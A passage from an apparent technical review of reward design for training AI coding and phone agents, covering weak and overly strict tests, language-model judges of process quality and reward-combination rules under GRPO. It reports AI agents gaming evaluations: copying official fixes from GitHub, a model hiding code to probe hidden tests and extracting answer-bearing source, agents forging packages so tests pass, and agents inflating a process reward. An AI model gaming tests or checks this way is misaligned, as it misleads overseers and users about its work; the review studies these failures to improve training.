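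Another difficulty is that the theorem treats all unsound reasoning as one class. Suppose half of an agent's runs use a sound method that passes 90% of the time, 40% are guesses that pass 25% of the time, and 10% use a shortcut that passes 95% of the time. The unsound runs together pass 39% of the time, so the theorem's assumption that sound runs pass more often holds, and the sound method becomes more common at first, with an average advantage of +0.255. But the shortcut has a larger advantage, +0.305. As the guesses disappear, the shortcut makes up more of the unsound runs, until they pass more often than the sound ones. The assumption is then false, and training starts to replace the sound method with the shortcut, even though sound reasoning increased at first.

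Wen and colleagues repeated the DAPO training and judged the model's reasoning along the way. The share of correct answers with sound reasoning rose from the earliest steps, as their theorem predicts. After 400 steps, the model answered most training questions correctly almost every time. But for the median question among these, the judge accepted the reasoning behind only about 70% of the correct answers. When every answer in a group passed, the binary reward could not discourage those with reasoning the judge had rejected.

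This is good evidence that outcome training improves reasoning, and some evidence that the improvement stops too early. The strength of this evidence depends on the judge, a model with about 8 billion parameters. The judge is told to count missing steps and incomplete justification as errors, so some of the rejected 30% may be sound but brief. This strictness could also widen the gap between the two models if the base model explains itself less fully. Wen and colleagues manually checked problems where the base model sometimes got the right answer but the judge rejected all of its reasoning, and agreed that the errors were real. This tests the rejections that matter most to their claim, but not how often the judge accepts flawed work. Asking the same judge three times also helps less than it might seem to, because a model is likely to repeat its mistakes.

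Another of their experiments relies less on the judge. They trained fresh copies of the base model to imitate solutions from different stages of the DAPO run, then tested the copies on AIME. Copies trained on later solutions did better, and those trained on solutions from the end of the run nearly matched the fully trained model. This was true even of solutions the judge had marked as flawed. Either the late "flawed" solutions contained only small errors, or the judge's verdict was a poor guide to what was useful to learn from. A trainer who wanted to use the verdict as a reward would need to know which explanation is right.

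### How often tests accept deficient work

Wen and colleagues use plain Pass@K for code because a program has to run correctly, which makes guessing much less likely. But their coding problems come from programming competitions. In a large repository, an agent can get an undeserved pass without guessing, by writing a fix that works in the cases the tests cover and fails in others.

The most direct evidence comes from software maintainers. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, recruited four maintainers from three projects in SWE-bench Verified. They reviewed 296 patches written by five models, of which 265 had passed the benchmark's tests, along with patches by human developers that the projects had already merged. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch, and they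 accepted only 68% of the human patches. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so that a model with 34% would score 50%. After this adjustment, the models still scored 24 percentage points lower than they had on the tests, and roughly half of the passing patches would not have been merged.

Many of these patches were correct rather than lucky. Some failed review because they were verbose or ignored the project's conventions, while others broke unrelated code or didn't fix the reported problem. The maintainers could not run the projects' usual automatic checks, and the agents had no chance to revise their work after feedback, as a human contributor normally would. But the reason for rejection matters less for training, because a binary reward ignores all of these faults.

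The differences between models don't suggest a steady decline in quality. From Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both the pass rate and the number of passing patches that failed to fix the problem rose sharply. From Claude 4 Opus to Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the main change was better code. One would not expect this if training mostly spread bad methods, but developers use many kinds of training, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of a binary reward. All five models also date from 2025 or earlier.

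Automatic comparisons find faults unrelated to style. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) examined patches from three coding agents and found that 7.8% counted as correct despite failing the developers' own test suite. It also generated new tests to compare each passing patch with the developers' fix, and found that 29.6% behaved differently. Issues often leave details open, so different behaviour isn't always wrong, and the 29.6% figure overstates the number of bad fixes.

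In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) used a language model to strengthen the tests. The model first wrote tests for code near the official fix that the existing tests did not cover. It then wrote subtly faulty patches that could still pass, and added tests to reject them. The stronger tests rejected 19.8% of the previously passing patches from the 30 highest-ranked agents (2,184 of 11,041). The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped to fifth place.

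One task was to change how Django, a web framework, passes a database password to another program. The official fix converts the password to text first. The original tests used only text passwords, so 25 patches without the conversion passed, though they would fail if the password were set to a number. The defect is real but small, and the agents could have avoided it only by anticipating a case that Yu and colleagues' summary of the issue doesn't mention. The 19.8% may include other omissions that a reviewer would forgive.

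*Veritas* (2026) used a simpler attack, removing one block of changes from the official fix and rerunning the tests. On DeepSWE, another coding benchmark, the altered fix still received full marks in 36 of 106 tasks, though some of the removed blocks may have been unnecessary. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, where reviewers confirmed that the altered result was defective, it passed the tests in 6 of 66 tasks.

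Checks outside coding can miss bad methods too. Scale Labs, part of the data company Scale AI, reports testing 16 medical agent systems on 750 real patient cases. It found that up to one in five correct verdicts rested on an investigation that the case writers had explicitly prohibited.

All these studies show that verifiers accept deficient work, which is necessary for training to spread it. None of them measures whether the deficient method passes *more often* than the sound one, which the expected-reward calculation requires. In the Django example, the patches with and without the conversion both pass the original tests. If they pass equally often, the binary reward gives neither an advantage, and the agent will keep whichever habit it already has. So these studies are stronger evidence that training fails to remove bad methods than that it spreads them.

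### Tests that reject good work

Reports that a benchmark is "broken" often refer to the opposite fault, where tests reject correct solutions because they demand something the instructions never mention. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published in July 2026, estimated that about 30% of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro were broken. Only a minority of these had tests that covered too little and so let incomplete fixes pass. Software engineers chose this as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, and a review by AI agents with a human making the final decision put the figure at 4.1%.

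Dan and colleagues, from Scale AI and Reflection AI, repaired or removed 480 of the same 731 tasks. Sorted by main defect, 403 of the 480 had faults of a kind that can make a correct solution fail, 22 gave away part of the solution or the tests, and 34 had insufficient tests. Many of the repairs to the 403 were changes to grading files, such as limiting a test script to the relevant part of the repository, so not all 403 are cases where someone saw a correct patch rejected. One of the 34 tasks with insufficient tests was to add a cache. Its tests covered only error handling, so a cache that stored nothing could pass.

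How an audit chooses what to examine affects whether it finds more tests that are too strict or too lenient. OpenAI's earlier audit, *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), found flaws in 59.4% of 138 tasks, mostly tests that rejected good work. But it had picked tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently, and unfair tests are concentrated among such tasks. Tests that are too lenient are more likely to be found among the tasks that models pass. The SWE-Bench Pro audits also drew on failed attempts, though not only on those, whereas *SWE-ABS* and *Veritas* searched for bad work that passes and found much more of it. METR had maintainers review 31 patches that had failed SWE-bench Verified's tests, and found a valid patch rejected on only one of 27 issues.

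The two faults affect training differently. Suppose unfair tests halve the pass rate of the sound method in the first example, from 90% to 45%. It still passes more often than guessing, at 25%, so training still moves in the right direction, only more slowly. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), which had agents rebuild old software, makes a related point about repeated attempts. Its audit found 28 defects in its own verifiers, of which 24 rejected good work and two accepted bad work. Rejecting good work denies an agent credit it deserved, but accepting bad work can limit the accuracy the agent can reach by trying again. In both cases where bad work was accepted, a verifier had relied on a measurement reported by the program under test instead of calculating it independently.

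Unfair tests can still do harm if they are unfair to only some methods. In one SWE-Bench Pro task, an agent had to list the applications installed on a Mac. The instructions led agents to report a name as "Sample.app", but the hidden test expected "Sample", as in the official fix. An agent that reasoned from the instructions would fail, while one that remembered or copied the official fix would pass. Training on such a task rewards remembering or copying a fix, which wouldn't carry over to a new bug.

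### When cheating passes more often

Copying is one of the few bad methods with evidence of an advantage over honest work. While preparing their benchmark, Dan and colleagues found that a leading model had copied official solutions word for word from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. When they blocked access to GitHub, the model solved only 237 of those tasks. On the other 114, copying had passed where the model's own work failed. They also describe *SWE-Bench Pro Verified*, a separate repair of the benchmark, in which blocking such leaks turned 186 of one model's passes into failures and only 15 failures into passes.

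In June 2026, METR (2026) reported how much this can distort a measurement. METR was estimating the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. It defined cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR counted these runs:

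| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR does not regard any of the three as a robust measure of the model's abilities. When it left out the cheating runs, it had no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, but METR says it changed no conclusions as a result.

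A trainer has to make the same choice as METR. A pass-or-fail verifier that misses cheating counts the run as a success, as in the last row. Honest attempts at long tasks often fail, so a cheat that works reliably earns a higher average reward, and repeated training will strengthen it. *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of very long programming tasks, cites earlier research in which this kind of gaming increased with reinforcement learning for reasoning. The third premise has its best support in cases like these.

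Other remedies are often worth trying before a quality judge. When agents couldn't download a software package they needed, some forged it elsewhere on the machine, and their work passed the tests there. Dan and colleagues caught these forgeries by applying each patch to a clean copy of the repository and running the tests again. Patches that relied on a forged package then failed. Retesting can't catch a forgery inside the patch itself, so they also search the patches and the run records for signs of one.

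## How a language-model judge scores a successful run

Better tests can catch an incomplete fix, but someone or something has to read the run to see that an agent tried ten near-identical edits before one worked. A trainer who gives this job to a language model must decide what evidence to show it, what to compare the run with, and what form its answer should take. Most published evidence on these choices comes from distinguishing passing runs from failing ones, and a design that does this well may still rank the passing runs poorly.

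### What the judge sees

The simplest choice is to show the judge only the final result. The judge then has little to read, and the agent's account of its own work can't sway the verdict. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues at Scale AI, 2026) uses this design to judge bug fixes. The judge gets the bug report, a checklist and the final patch, but not the rest of the run, because earlier research had found that an agent's written thinking can unduly influence a verifier. Such a judge can't detect waste or a missing test, so it would give the two bug-fixing runs from the opening the same score if they ended in the same patch.

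The action log, meaning the agent's commands and their output, fills that gap. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes two agents that had to speed up a slow database query without changing its results. Both wrote a faster query. One agent waited five minutes for the original query to finish and compared the two outputs. The other built a new database and never compared the outputs on the real one, and its solution turned out to be wrong. A judge with the log can see this difference. The log may add less for finding defects in the code itself, as the small gain for Luo and colleagues' review agents suggests.

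The agent's stated reasoning can help a judge tell a reasoned edit from a guess. It is also the least trustworthy part of the record, as the false claim about cattrs showed. Training can make the reasoning more persuasive without making the work better (a later section covers this risk). A builder can withhold the reasoning from the judge or show it alongside evidence that could contradict it. The *BlueLM-GUI Technical Report* (2026), from the phone maker vivo, describes the second approach for an agent that operates phone apps. The judge gets the user's goal, everything the agent wrote and did, and the screen at every step.

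Some effects of a run appear in neither the log nor the agent's messages. In their survey *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026) write that software with a graphical interface often leaves traces that a program can check, such as a changed web address or a completed database transaction. They caution that this evidence may still be incomplete or open to gaming.

In *Learning What to Change*, Wang, Su and colleagues (2026) make the most systematic use of saved state. They trained a tutoring agent that maintains course files, practice records and a profile of what each student knows. Their method, State-Verified Reinforcement Learning, starts every run from an identical copy of this workspace and saves snapshots of it before the run, after each tool call and at the end. Fixed rules compare the snapshots to check what the agent changed and in what order. The judge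 reads the conversation, the saved files, the final state of the student's records and the output of the agent's tools. Each item has an identifier, and the judge must cite identifiers to support its scores. If it cites one that doesn't exist, it has to try again, up to three times.

The judge can therefore read the handout that the agent claims to have saved. But a valid identifier doesn't prove that the item supports the score, and a judge may overlook evidence that its criteria don't cover. Wang and colleagues' judge gives 0 to 4 points each for correctness (50% of the total weight), completeness (25%), grounding in the source material (15%) and clarity (10%). Before training, 169 of the agent's 180 test runs passed the content assessment, but 77 of those (45.6%) failed for other reasons. In one of these failed runs, a student asked for an explanation of conditional probability. The agent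 saved an accurate handout, then logged a learning event that updated the student's profile, although the student had submitted no work. The judge gave the handout full credit. None of its four criteria covers whether the profile should have changed, but the fixed rules caught the error.

Training raised the agent's weighted success rate from 51.5% to 80.7%, while the share of runs that passed the content assessment stayed at 93.9%. Nearly all of the gain therefore came from behaviour that the fixed rules check. Wang and colleagues trained the agent only with the complete method, so their experiment can't show how much the judge contributed.

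### Whether the judge knows that the run passed

Wang and colleagues don't show the judge any results from the fixed rules, which keeps its score more independent. If the judge is shown that the tests passed, it may excuse a doubtful patch. A low score given without that information can alert the trainer to weak tests. But showing the judge the results makes it less likely to reject an unusual but correct solution. Wang and colleagues didn't compare the two arrangements.

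The result is rarely hidden completely from the judge, because the log usually includes the agent's own test runs, which may reveal it. State-Verified Reinforcement Learning also gives the judge a run only after the rules have found no critical violation, such as an unauthorized change to the profile.

In an all-pass group, the verifier's result is the same for every run, so it can't help the judge rank them. Showing it to the judge could do harm if it led the judge to score every run near the top. *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) proves that a judge that gives every run in a GRPO group the same score adds no ranking of its own, so training depends only on whether each run succeeded and has nothing to learn from when they all did. The judge seldom needs the verifier's result, because the training program already has it and can apply it afterwards.

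### What the judge compares the run with

A judge with no reference has to rely on its own knowledge. In *Agentic Rubrics* (2026), a shorter account of their work, Raghavendra and colleagues liken this to reviewing a code change from just the edited lines and the title of the issue. A general rubric, such as the four criteria for the tutoring agent, at least makes the judge consider the same points every time. But "the fix is complete" means something different for each bug, and the judge still has to work out what. (SWE-TRACE, which a later section covers, also uses a rubric.)

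Agentic Rubrics moves that work to an earlier stage:

1. **Explore the code.** An agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the main experiments, gets the bug report and the repository as it was before the fix. It can search files, read code and run commands for up to 30 turns, but has no access to the hidden tests or the official fix.
2. **Write the criteria.** The agent writes about 20 yes-or-no criteria and gives each a weight from 1 to 3. They cover whether the edits are small and in the right place, whether the patch does what the report requires, whether it avoids cheating such as weakened tests, and whether the code will run as intended.
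3. **Grade the patches.** A separate judge, GPT-5, marks each criterion as met (*s* = 1) or not met (*s* = 0) without running any code.

With weights *w*, the score is

$$S = \frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

To test the method, Raghavendra and colleagues had two small models attempt each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified 16 times. They then used different methods to pick one patch per task and counted how often the chosen patch passed the hidden tests.

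| Method of choosing among 16 patches | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 22.6% | 39.6% |
| Similarity to the other 15 patches | 33.2% | 47.6% |
| Tests written by an agent | 33.6% | 49.0% |
| Similarity to a fix written by an agent | 35.0% | 49.6% |
| Judge without a reference | 37.1% | 50.2% |
| Judge with a task-specific rubric | 40.6% | 54.2% |
| Perfect choice | 51.4% | 65.6% |

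For Qwen3-32B, the rubric closed 63% of the gap between random and perfect choice, compared with 50% for the judge alone. Much of this advantage came from exploring the code. When the same model wrote rubrics from the bug report alone, the result fell by 4.0 points for Qwen3-32B, to slightly below the judge without a rubric, but by only 1.4 points for Qwen3-Coder. A rubric written without the code might require a patch to change "the file that generates the HTML", whereas one written after exploring the code names the file and the class.

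Specific criteria also make grading easier. Replacing GPT-5 with the smaller GPT-5-mini as the grader lowered the result for Qwen3-Coder from 54.2% to 52.6%, which is within the margin of error. When GPT-5 graded 100 of Sonnet's criteria five times each, its answer changed on 2% of them, which shows that it was consistent but not that it was accurate. Writing a rubric cost about 25 cents per task, and grading a patch cost about 0.3 cents. If training returned to a task ten times with eight runs each, the total would be about 49 cents, or 0.6 cents per run. A judge that also read the action logs would cost more.

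The evidence is less encouraging for ranking patches that have already passed. Nearly all of these got full marks for meeting the requirements and not cheating, so most of the remaining differences came from the size and location of the edits. The rubrics are also least dependable on these two points. The developers' own fixes, which averaged 0.82 overall, tended to lose marks here because some criteria specify exactly where to make the change. One rubric for a Django bug restricts the edit to lines 1218–1230 of one file.

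Raghavendra and colleagues also looked at patches that passed the tests but scored below 0.7. In a sample of 100 tasks, only 54% of the criteria these patches failed raised a substantive concern, such as an unaddressed cause or a missing edge case. The other 46% were too prescriptive, redundant or otherwise unhelpful. GPT-5 also made this classification, using the official fix and tests as a guide, so the check itself relied on a language model's judgment.

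One of the useful rejections was of a patch for matplotlib, which crashed when a user saved a figure with a smaller plot inside it and asked for tight margins. The agent's patch stopped the crash by reporting the inner plot's size as zero, and the tests passed. But matplotlib would then ignore the inner plot when setting the margins, so the saved figure could come out wrong. The rubric required the inner plot to keep its position and size.

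A reference solution gives the judge a more concrete standard, but scoring by similarity penalizes sound alternatives, as AgentLens did with the Sphinx fix. In the table, scoring by similarity to an agent's fix did worse than a judge with no reference. A judge could instead use the reference to learn what the fix has to achieve and then assess whether the run achieved it. HaPRL, which a later section covers, takes its references from records of human work. In *AgentEvolver* (Zhai, Tao and colleagues, 2025), an agent first explores the software, and a language model then writes tasks based on what the agent did, so each task comes with a solution. An agent replays the solution to confirm that it works.

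Other runs at the same task are the most natural standard for waste, as the two pytest runs described earlier showed.

### A single score, or several

In the simplest method, the judge reads the run and writes one number as its score. The main weakness is that many runs get the same score. Kwok and colleagues found that such a judge gave both runs the same score in 27% of comparisons on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks for agents.

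Their remedy uses information that the judge normally throws away. Before a language model writes a score, it assigns a probability to every score it could write. Suppose that for one run a judge gives a 60% probability to 15 out of 20 and 40% to 16, and that for another it gives 60% to 15 and 40% to 14. An ordinary judge would write 15 both times. LLM-as-a-Verifier calculates the average that the probabilities imply, which is 15.4 for one run and 14.6 for the other. It also averages over several criteria and repeated readings:

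$$R = \underset{c,\,k}{\text{mean}}\left[\,\sum_{s} s \cdot p_{c,k}(s)\right]$$

*p* is the probability that the judge assigns to score *s* on criterion *c* in reading *k*. The sum is the average score that a single reading implies, and *R* is the mean of those averages.

Kwok and colleagues tested how often the judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored a successful run above a failed run at the same task. Accuracy rose from 73.1% using only the most probable score to 77.5% using the 20 most probable. In separate tests, it rose from 74.7% with one reading to 77.4% with 16, and from about 76% with one criterion to 78.3% with three. The gains are useful but modest, and the judge still gets more than one in five comparisons wrong. The method works most directly with models whose probabilities are available, though Kwok and colleagues also describe a workaround for other models.

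In these tests one run had passed and the other had failed, so a tie was always a mistake, but two passing runs may be equally good. Averaging the probabilities will nearly always give them different scores, and GRPO enlarges small differences when it divides by the standard deviation. If four runs score 0.90, 0.90, 0.90 and 0.91 and nothing else enters the reward, the last gets an advantage of +1.73 and the others get −0.58. A trainer who uses fine-grained scores on passing runs should first check that the differences exceed the judge's normal variation, or round the scores to remove small differences.

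Scoring each criterion separately shows why a run lost marks and lets the trainer reweight the criteria without rerunning the judge. But if two criteria describe the same fault, the run loses marks for it twice. Raghavendra and colleagues include "redundant" among their labels for unhelpful criteria.

### Labels for each step

Labels for individual steps give the most detail, because they can mark the useless parts of a successful run. SCOPE-RL and AgentEvolver both use a language model to assess steps. In BlueLM-GUI, the judge does this as well as scoring the run as a whole. It first decides which sub-goals the task requires and how many the agent reached. The training program queries it several times and takes a majority vote, then calculates

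$$R = 0.5 \times \frac{\text{necessary sub-goals reached}}{\text{necessary sub-goals}} + 0.5 \times \frac{\text{necessary sub-goals}}{\text{steps taken}}$$

If a task has four necessary sub-goals, an agent that reaches all of them in 8 steps scores 0.75, and one that takes 16 steps scores 0.625. Extra steps lower the score, as intended, but the second half of the formula doesn't depend on success. An agent that reached none of the sub-goals and quit after two steps would score 1.0, more than either successful run. The report describes this half as measuring how many of the agent's steps were needed. By that description the failed run would score 0, so the actual program may differ from the printed formula. Limiting the second half to successful runs would prevent this problem for anyone who copies the formula.

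The judge also labels each step +1 if it was necessary, 0 if it was harmless but useless, and −1 if it took the task off course. The program subtracts the run's average label from each label, divides by the standard deviation, and adds the result to the run's own advantage. In an eight-step run with six necessary steps and two useless ones, the necessary steps get +0.58 and the useless ones −1.73. This targets wasted steps directly, even when every run in the group passed. But each label counts only relative to the others in the run, so if half the steps in a bad run were useless and the other half harmful, the useless ones would get +1.

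vivo tested how much the judging procedure matters by training the agent with two versions. The earlier version read each run once and accepted it if it met any one of several conditions. The later one checked separate conditions, tied each to a particular screen, required all of them to hold, and read each run five times. The agent's success rate on vivo's own 150-task benchmark was 72.5% with the earlier version and 77.4% with the later one. The difference is equivalent to about seven tasks, and because vivo changed the conditions and the number of readings together, it isn't clear which helped.

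### Ranking the runs of a group

GRPO depends only on how the runs in a group compare, so a judge can rank them instead of scoring each one alone. But *GRRM* (2026), a study of machine translation, points out that when a judge ranks a worse output above a better one, the update pushes the model in the wrong direction.

*ArenaRL* (2026) ranks agents' runs by tournament. In its most thorough version, the judge compares every pair of runs, including how the agent worked, and each run's score is the share of its comparisons that it wins. The number of comparisons grows roughly with the square of the number of runs, from 28 for eight runs to 120 for sixteen, so *ArenaRL* uses this version mainly as a standard for testing tournaments with fewer comparisons.

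Kwok and colleagues reduce the cost in two stages. They first arrange the runs in a random ring and compare neighbours, so that each run appears once in the first position and once in the second. This offsets any tendency of the judge to favour one position. The runs that do best become "pivots", and every other run then faces only those. With *N* runs and *k* pivots, the number of comparisons is

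$$N + k(N-k) + \frac{k(k-1)}{2}$$

With 16 runs and three pivots, the method needs 58 comparisons instead of 120. With eight runs and two pivots, it needs 21 instead of 28, which saves little. The method is also designed to find the best run, whereas GRPO learns from the position of every run, and the method rarely compares the weaker runs with each other.

Another drawback of ranking passing runs is that it discards the size of the differences between them. If a judge puts four runs in strict order, their win rates are 1, ⅔, ⅓ and 0, whether the last is much worse than the first or almost as good. With no other reward, GRPO would give the last run an advantage of −1.34 in either case.

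*Prioritizing the Best* (2026) avoids this by allowing ties. Its judge reads all the answers that passed the verifier together and sorts them into tiers. The program turns the tiers into scores that average zero among the passing answers, with higher tiers scoring more. If all the answers are in the same tier, every score is zero. This suits all-pass groups well, since the judge can rate the runs as equally good. However, the method was designed for reasoning about images and text. An agent's record can be far longer than a single answer, and a judge may not be able to read eight of them carefully.

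### Reading the run or testing the result

All the judges described so far are passive, meaning they only read what others have collected. An active judge runs code or inspects the environment itself, as the reviewer of the cattrs change did, so it can find facts that nobody recorded.

Running code isn't always a better way to judge patches. Raghavendra and colleagues found that choosing patches with agent-written tests gave worse results than using the rubric, at 33.6% compared with 40.6% for Qwen3-32B. The tests also cost more, at about 52 cents per task to write them and run them on 16 patches, compared with 29 cents for the rubric. A generated test may fail to run, or every candidate may pass it. Combining the tests with the rubric worked better than either alone, probably because each can catch problems the other misses, such as an error that is hard to see by reading or a requirement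 that no test covers.

An active judge also needs the environment to be available when it starts grading. A program can easily copy a code repository, but vivo notes that it can't restore a real phone to an earlier state. Wang and colleagues' snapshots partly solve this problem because they preserve even temporary changes that the agent later overwrote.

When vivo selects runs as training examples, it uses three separate evaluators. One checks the final state of the phone directly, for example whether a file exists or a setting is on. Another checks the sub-goals, and the third looks for detours and for runs that only appear to make progress. The direct check carries the most weight. If it finds a failure, the run doesn't count as a success, whatever the others conclude. If it finds a success but both of the others object, a person decides, since the right final state doesn't prove that the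 work was good. When the phone's state can't settle the question, the other two evaluators have to agree, or a person decides.

### A rubric applied to the two bug fixes

To see how these choices work together, suppose a judge scores the two runs from the opening on four criteria, each from 0 to 4. The judge sees the final patch and the action log, but not the verifier's result. Both runs end with an equally complete patch. Both agents ran the existing tests after their last edit, but neither wrote a new test for the bug, so each gets 3 for testing. The weights and scores are illustrative.

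| Criterion | Weight | Careful run | Retrying run | Could a program check it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cause found | 30% | 4 | 0 | Hardly; it can check only for signs, such as a script that reproduces the bug |
| Fix complete | 35% | 4 | 4 | Partly, with stronger tests |
| Result tested | 20% | 3 | 3 | Mostly, from the commands after the last edit |
| Little waste | 15% | 4 | 0 | Partly, by counting near-identical edits |
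| **Total, from 0 to 1** | 100% | **0.95** | **0.50** | |

The careful run's total is (0.30 × 4 + 0.35 × 4 + 0.20 × 3 + 0.15 × 4) / 4 = 0.95. The retrying run's total is 0.45 lower, at 0.50, because it scores lower on cause and waste. Its testing score is the same, since an agent that retries until the tests pass must have run them. If its patch also missed a case and got 2 for completeness, its total would fall to about 0.33.

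A program can check for more than whether the agent ran a test command. If the agent wrote a test for the bug, the program can also run that test on the original code, where it should fail. A test that passes both before and after the fix is no evidence that the fix worked. Checks like this are repeatable and take little compute, and they let the judge focus on whether the agent understood the cause of the bug.

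The weights matter more for the two difficult cases described earlier. The agent that searched for a long time but then found the cause and tested its fix thoroughly might get 4, 4, 4 and 1, for a total of 0.89. The agent that changed one line and tested nothing might get 2 for the cause, because the log doesn't show how it knew the answer, then 4, 0 and 4, for a total of 0.65. If the trainer cut the weight of testing to 5% and doubled the weight of waste to 30%, the untested fix would score higher, with 0.80 against 0.78.

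## How the judge's score is combined with the verifier's reward

GRPO needs one reward per run, so a trainer who has both a verifier and a judge must turn two results into one number. Let *v* be the verifier's result (1 for a pass, 0 for a failure) and *q* the process score, from 0 to 1. A weight λ sets how much the process score counts, and a threshold *t* turns it into a yes or no. Trainers can choose among five rules:

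| Rule | Reward | What a failed run can earn |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum without a gate | *v* + λ*q*, any λ | Up to λ, possibly more than a pass |
| Multiplication by a correctness gate | *v* × *q* | 0 |
| Separate bands | *v* + λ*q*, with λ below 1 | Up to λ, always less than a pass |
| Veto | 1 if *v* = 1 and *q* ≥ *t*, otherwise 0 | 0 |
| Filtering before fine-tuning | None; the model imitates runs with *v* = 1 and *q* ≥ *t* | Nothing, because the trainer drops it |

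The weighted sum and the bands use the same formula and differ only in the limit on λ. With λ = 2, a failed run with a process score of 0.9 gets a reward of 1.8, while a pass with a score of 0.2 gets 1.4. If λ is below 1, failures get between 0 and λ and passes get between 1 and 1 + λ, so every pass gets a higher reward than any failure.

A weighted sum also lets the agent raise its reward without solving more tasks. In *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026), video-editing agents trained with a fixed weight on a judge's process scores. After update 30, their process reward rose while their outcome reward fell. By the end, 44.1% of their runs were cut short, compared with 0.3% for agents trained on the outcome alone. Reducing the weight to zero between updates 20 and 30 fixed most of this. The agent then averaged 0.568 on three types of task, compared with 0.559 for outcome-only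 training. On another type, it improved on the untrained agent by 0.141, compared with 0.050 for outcome-only training.

A correctness gate blocks this route, because a failed run earns nothing for its process. HaPRL and SCOPE-RL both use one. A gated reward can also be a sum rather than a product. *ReCode* (2025), a method for training code-writing models, adds the process score to the outcome reward only when the code is correct. Leaving aside a separate reward for format, the total is *v* + *vq*. Passing runs then score in a separate range from failed runs, which all score zero.

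### One group under two rules

Suppose three of four runs pass, with process scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2. The fourth fails and gets a quality of 0. The table gives each run's reward and, in brackets, its advantage, which is the reward minus the group mean. The bands use λ = 0.5.

| Run | Binary reward | Multiplication | Bands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean pass (0.9) | 1 (+0.25) | 0.90 (+0.40) | 1.45 (+0.45) |
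| Clean pass (0.9) | 1 (+0.25) | 0.90 (+0.40) | 1.45 (+0.45) |
| Lucky pass (0.2) | 1 (+0.25) | 0.20 (−0.30) | 1.10 (+0.10) |
| Failure | 0 (−0.75) | 0 (−0.50) | 0 (−1.00) |
| **Group mean** | 0.75 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The lucky pass gets a negative advantage under multiplication and a small positive one under the bands. Dividing by the standard deviation would change the sizes of these advantages but not their signs.

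Neither rule always treats a lucky pass this way. Under multiplication, training discourages a pass when its process score is below the group's mean reward, which is the pass rate times the average process score of the passes. Here that is 0.75 × 0.67, or 0.5. The bar is low when few runs pass and rises as the agent improves. The next table follows one lucky pass (0.2) in groups of eight where any other passes score 0.9:

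| Runs that pass, out of eight | Binary | Multiplication | Bands |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (only the lucky one) | +0.88 | +0.18 | +0.96 |
| 2 | +0.75 | +0.06 | +0.78 |
| 4 | +0.50 | −0.16 | +0.42 |
| 6 | +0.25 | −0.39 | +0.06 |
| 8 | 0 | −0.61 | −0.31 |

The choice therefore matters most when successes are rare. An agent that has passed once in eight attempts has little to learn from except that pass, and even if the pass was clumsy, the agent may learn from it which file to edit. The judge may also be wrong. It can give a low score to a sound but unusual solution, like the Sphinx fix that AgentLens marked down, and multiplying by that score nearly cancels the verifier's reward. These are both reasons to prefer bands early in training, but the first pass on a very hard task is often a guess, and bands reinforce it almost as strongly as a clean pass.

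A reasonable policy is to use bands while passes are scarce or the judge is untested, then switch to multiplication once the agent solves most attempts and has clean passes to learn from. None of the experiments below compares the two methods on agents at different pass rates, so this is a judgment based on the arithmetic.

Dividing by the group's standard deviation can cancel the effect of the judge's score. If only one run in the group passes and the failures earn 0, that run's advantage is the same whether its reward is 0.2 or 1. A trainer who wants a low process score to weaken the reinforcement of a single lucky pass has to skip the division. If the judge gives that run exactly 0, multiplying the judge's score by the verifier's reward gives it the same reward as a failure.

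### How small differences become large pushes

Dividing by the standard deviation causes more trouble when every run passes. If four passing runs have process scores of 0.80, 0.81, 0.80 and 0.79, the mean is 0.80 and the standard deviation is about 0.007, so the advantages are 0, +1.41, 0 and −1.41. A difference of 0.01 from the mean, which could easily be noise, then affects the model's update more than a pass (+1) or a failure (−1) does in an evenly split group.

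*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), on training recommender systems, proves that dividing by the group's standard deviation makes the squared advantages add up to the same total in every group whose rewards aren't all equal, however small the differences. For example, a run that scores slightly above seven equal ones gets the same advantage as a single success among seven failures. Lowering λ doesn't shrink the advantages in an all-pass group, because the division cancels λ too.

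In a mixed group, the same noise has almost no effect. Suppose three passes score 0.80, 0.81 and 0.79, the fourth run fails with quality 0, and the trainer uses bands with λ = 0.5. After the division, the advantages of the best and worst passes differ by only about 0.02, compared with 2.83 in the all-pass group. A judge that seems harmless early in training can therefore start to dominate the updates once the agent passes most of the time.

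Noise can also reverse the sign of an advantage. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) points out that this becomes likely when the judge's random error is about as large as the true difference between a run and its group's average. If the error is normally distributed, the sign is wrong about 16% of the time when the two are equal in size, and about 31% of the time when the error is twice the true difference. Skipping the division doesn't prevent these reversals, but it keeps them small. The advantages in the example become 0, +0.01, 0 and −0.01, compared with ±0.5 for pass and failure in the evenly split group. Real differences still affect the advantages. If the scores were 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2, the last run would get −0.53.

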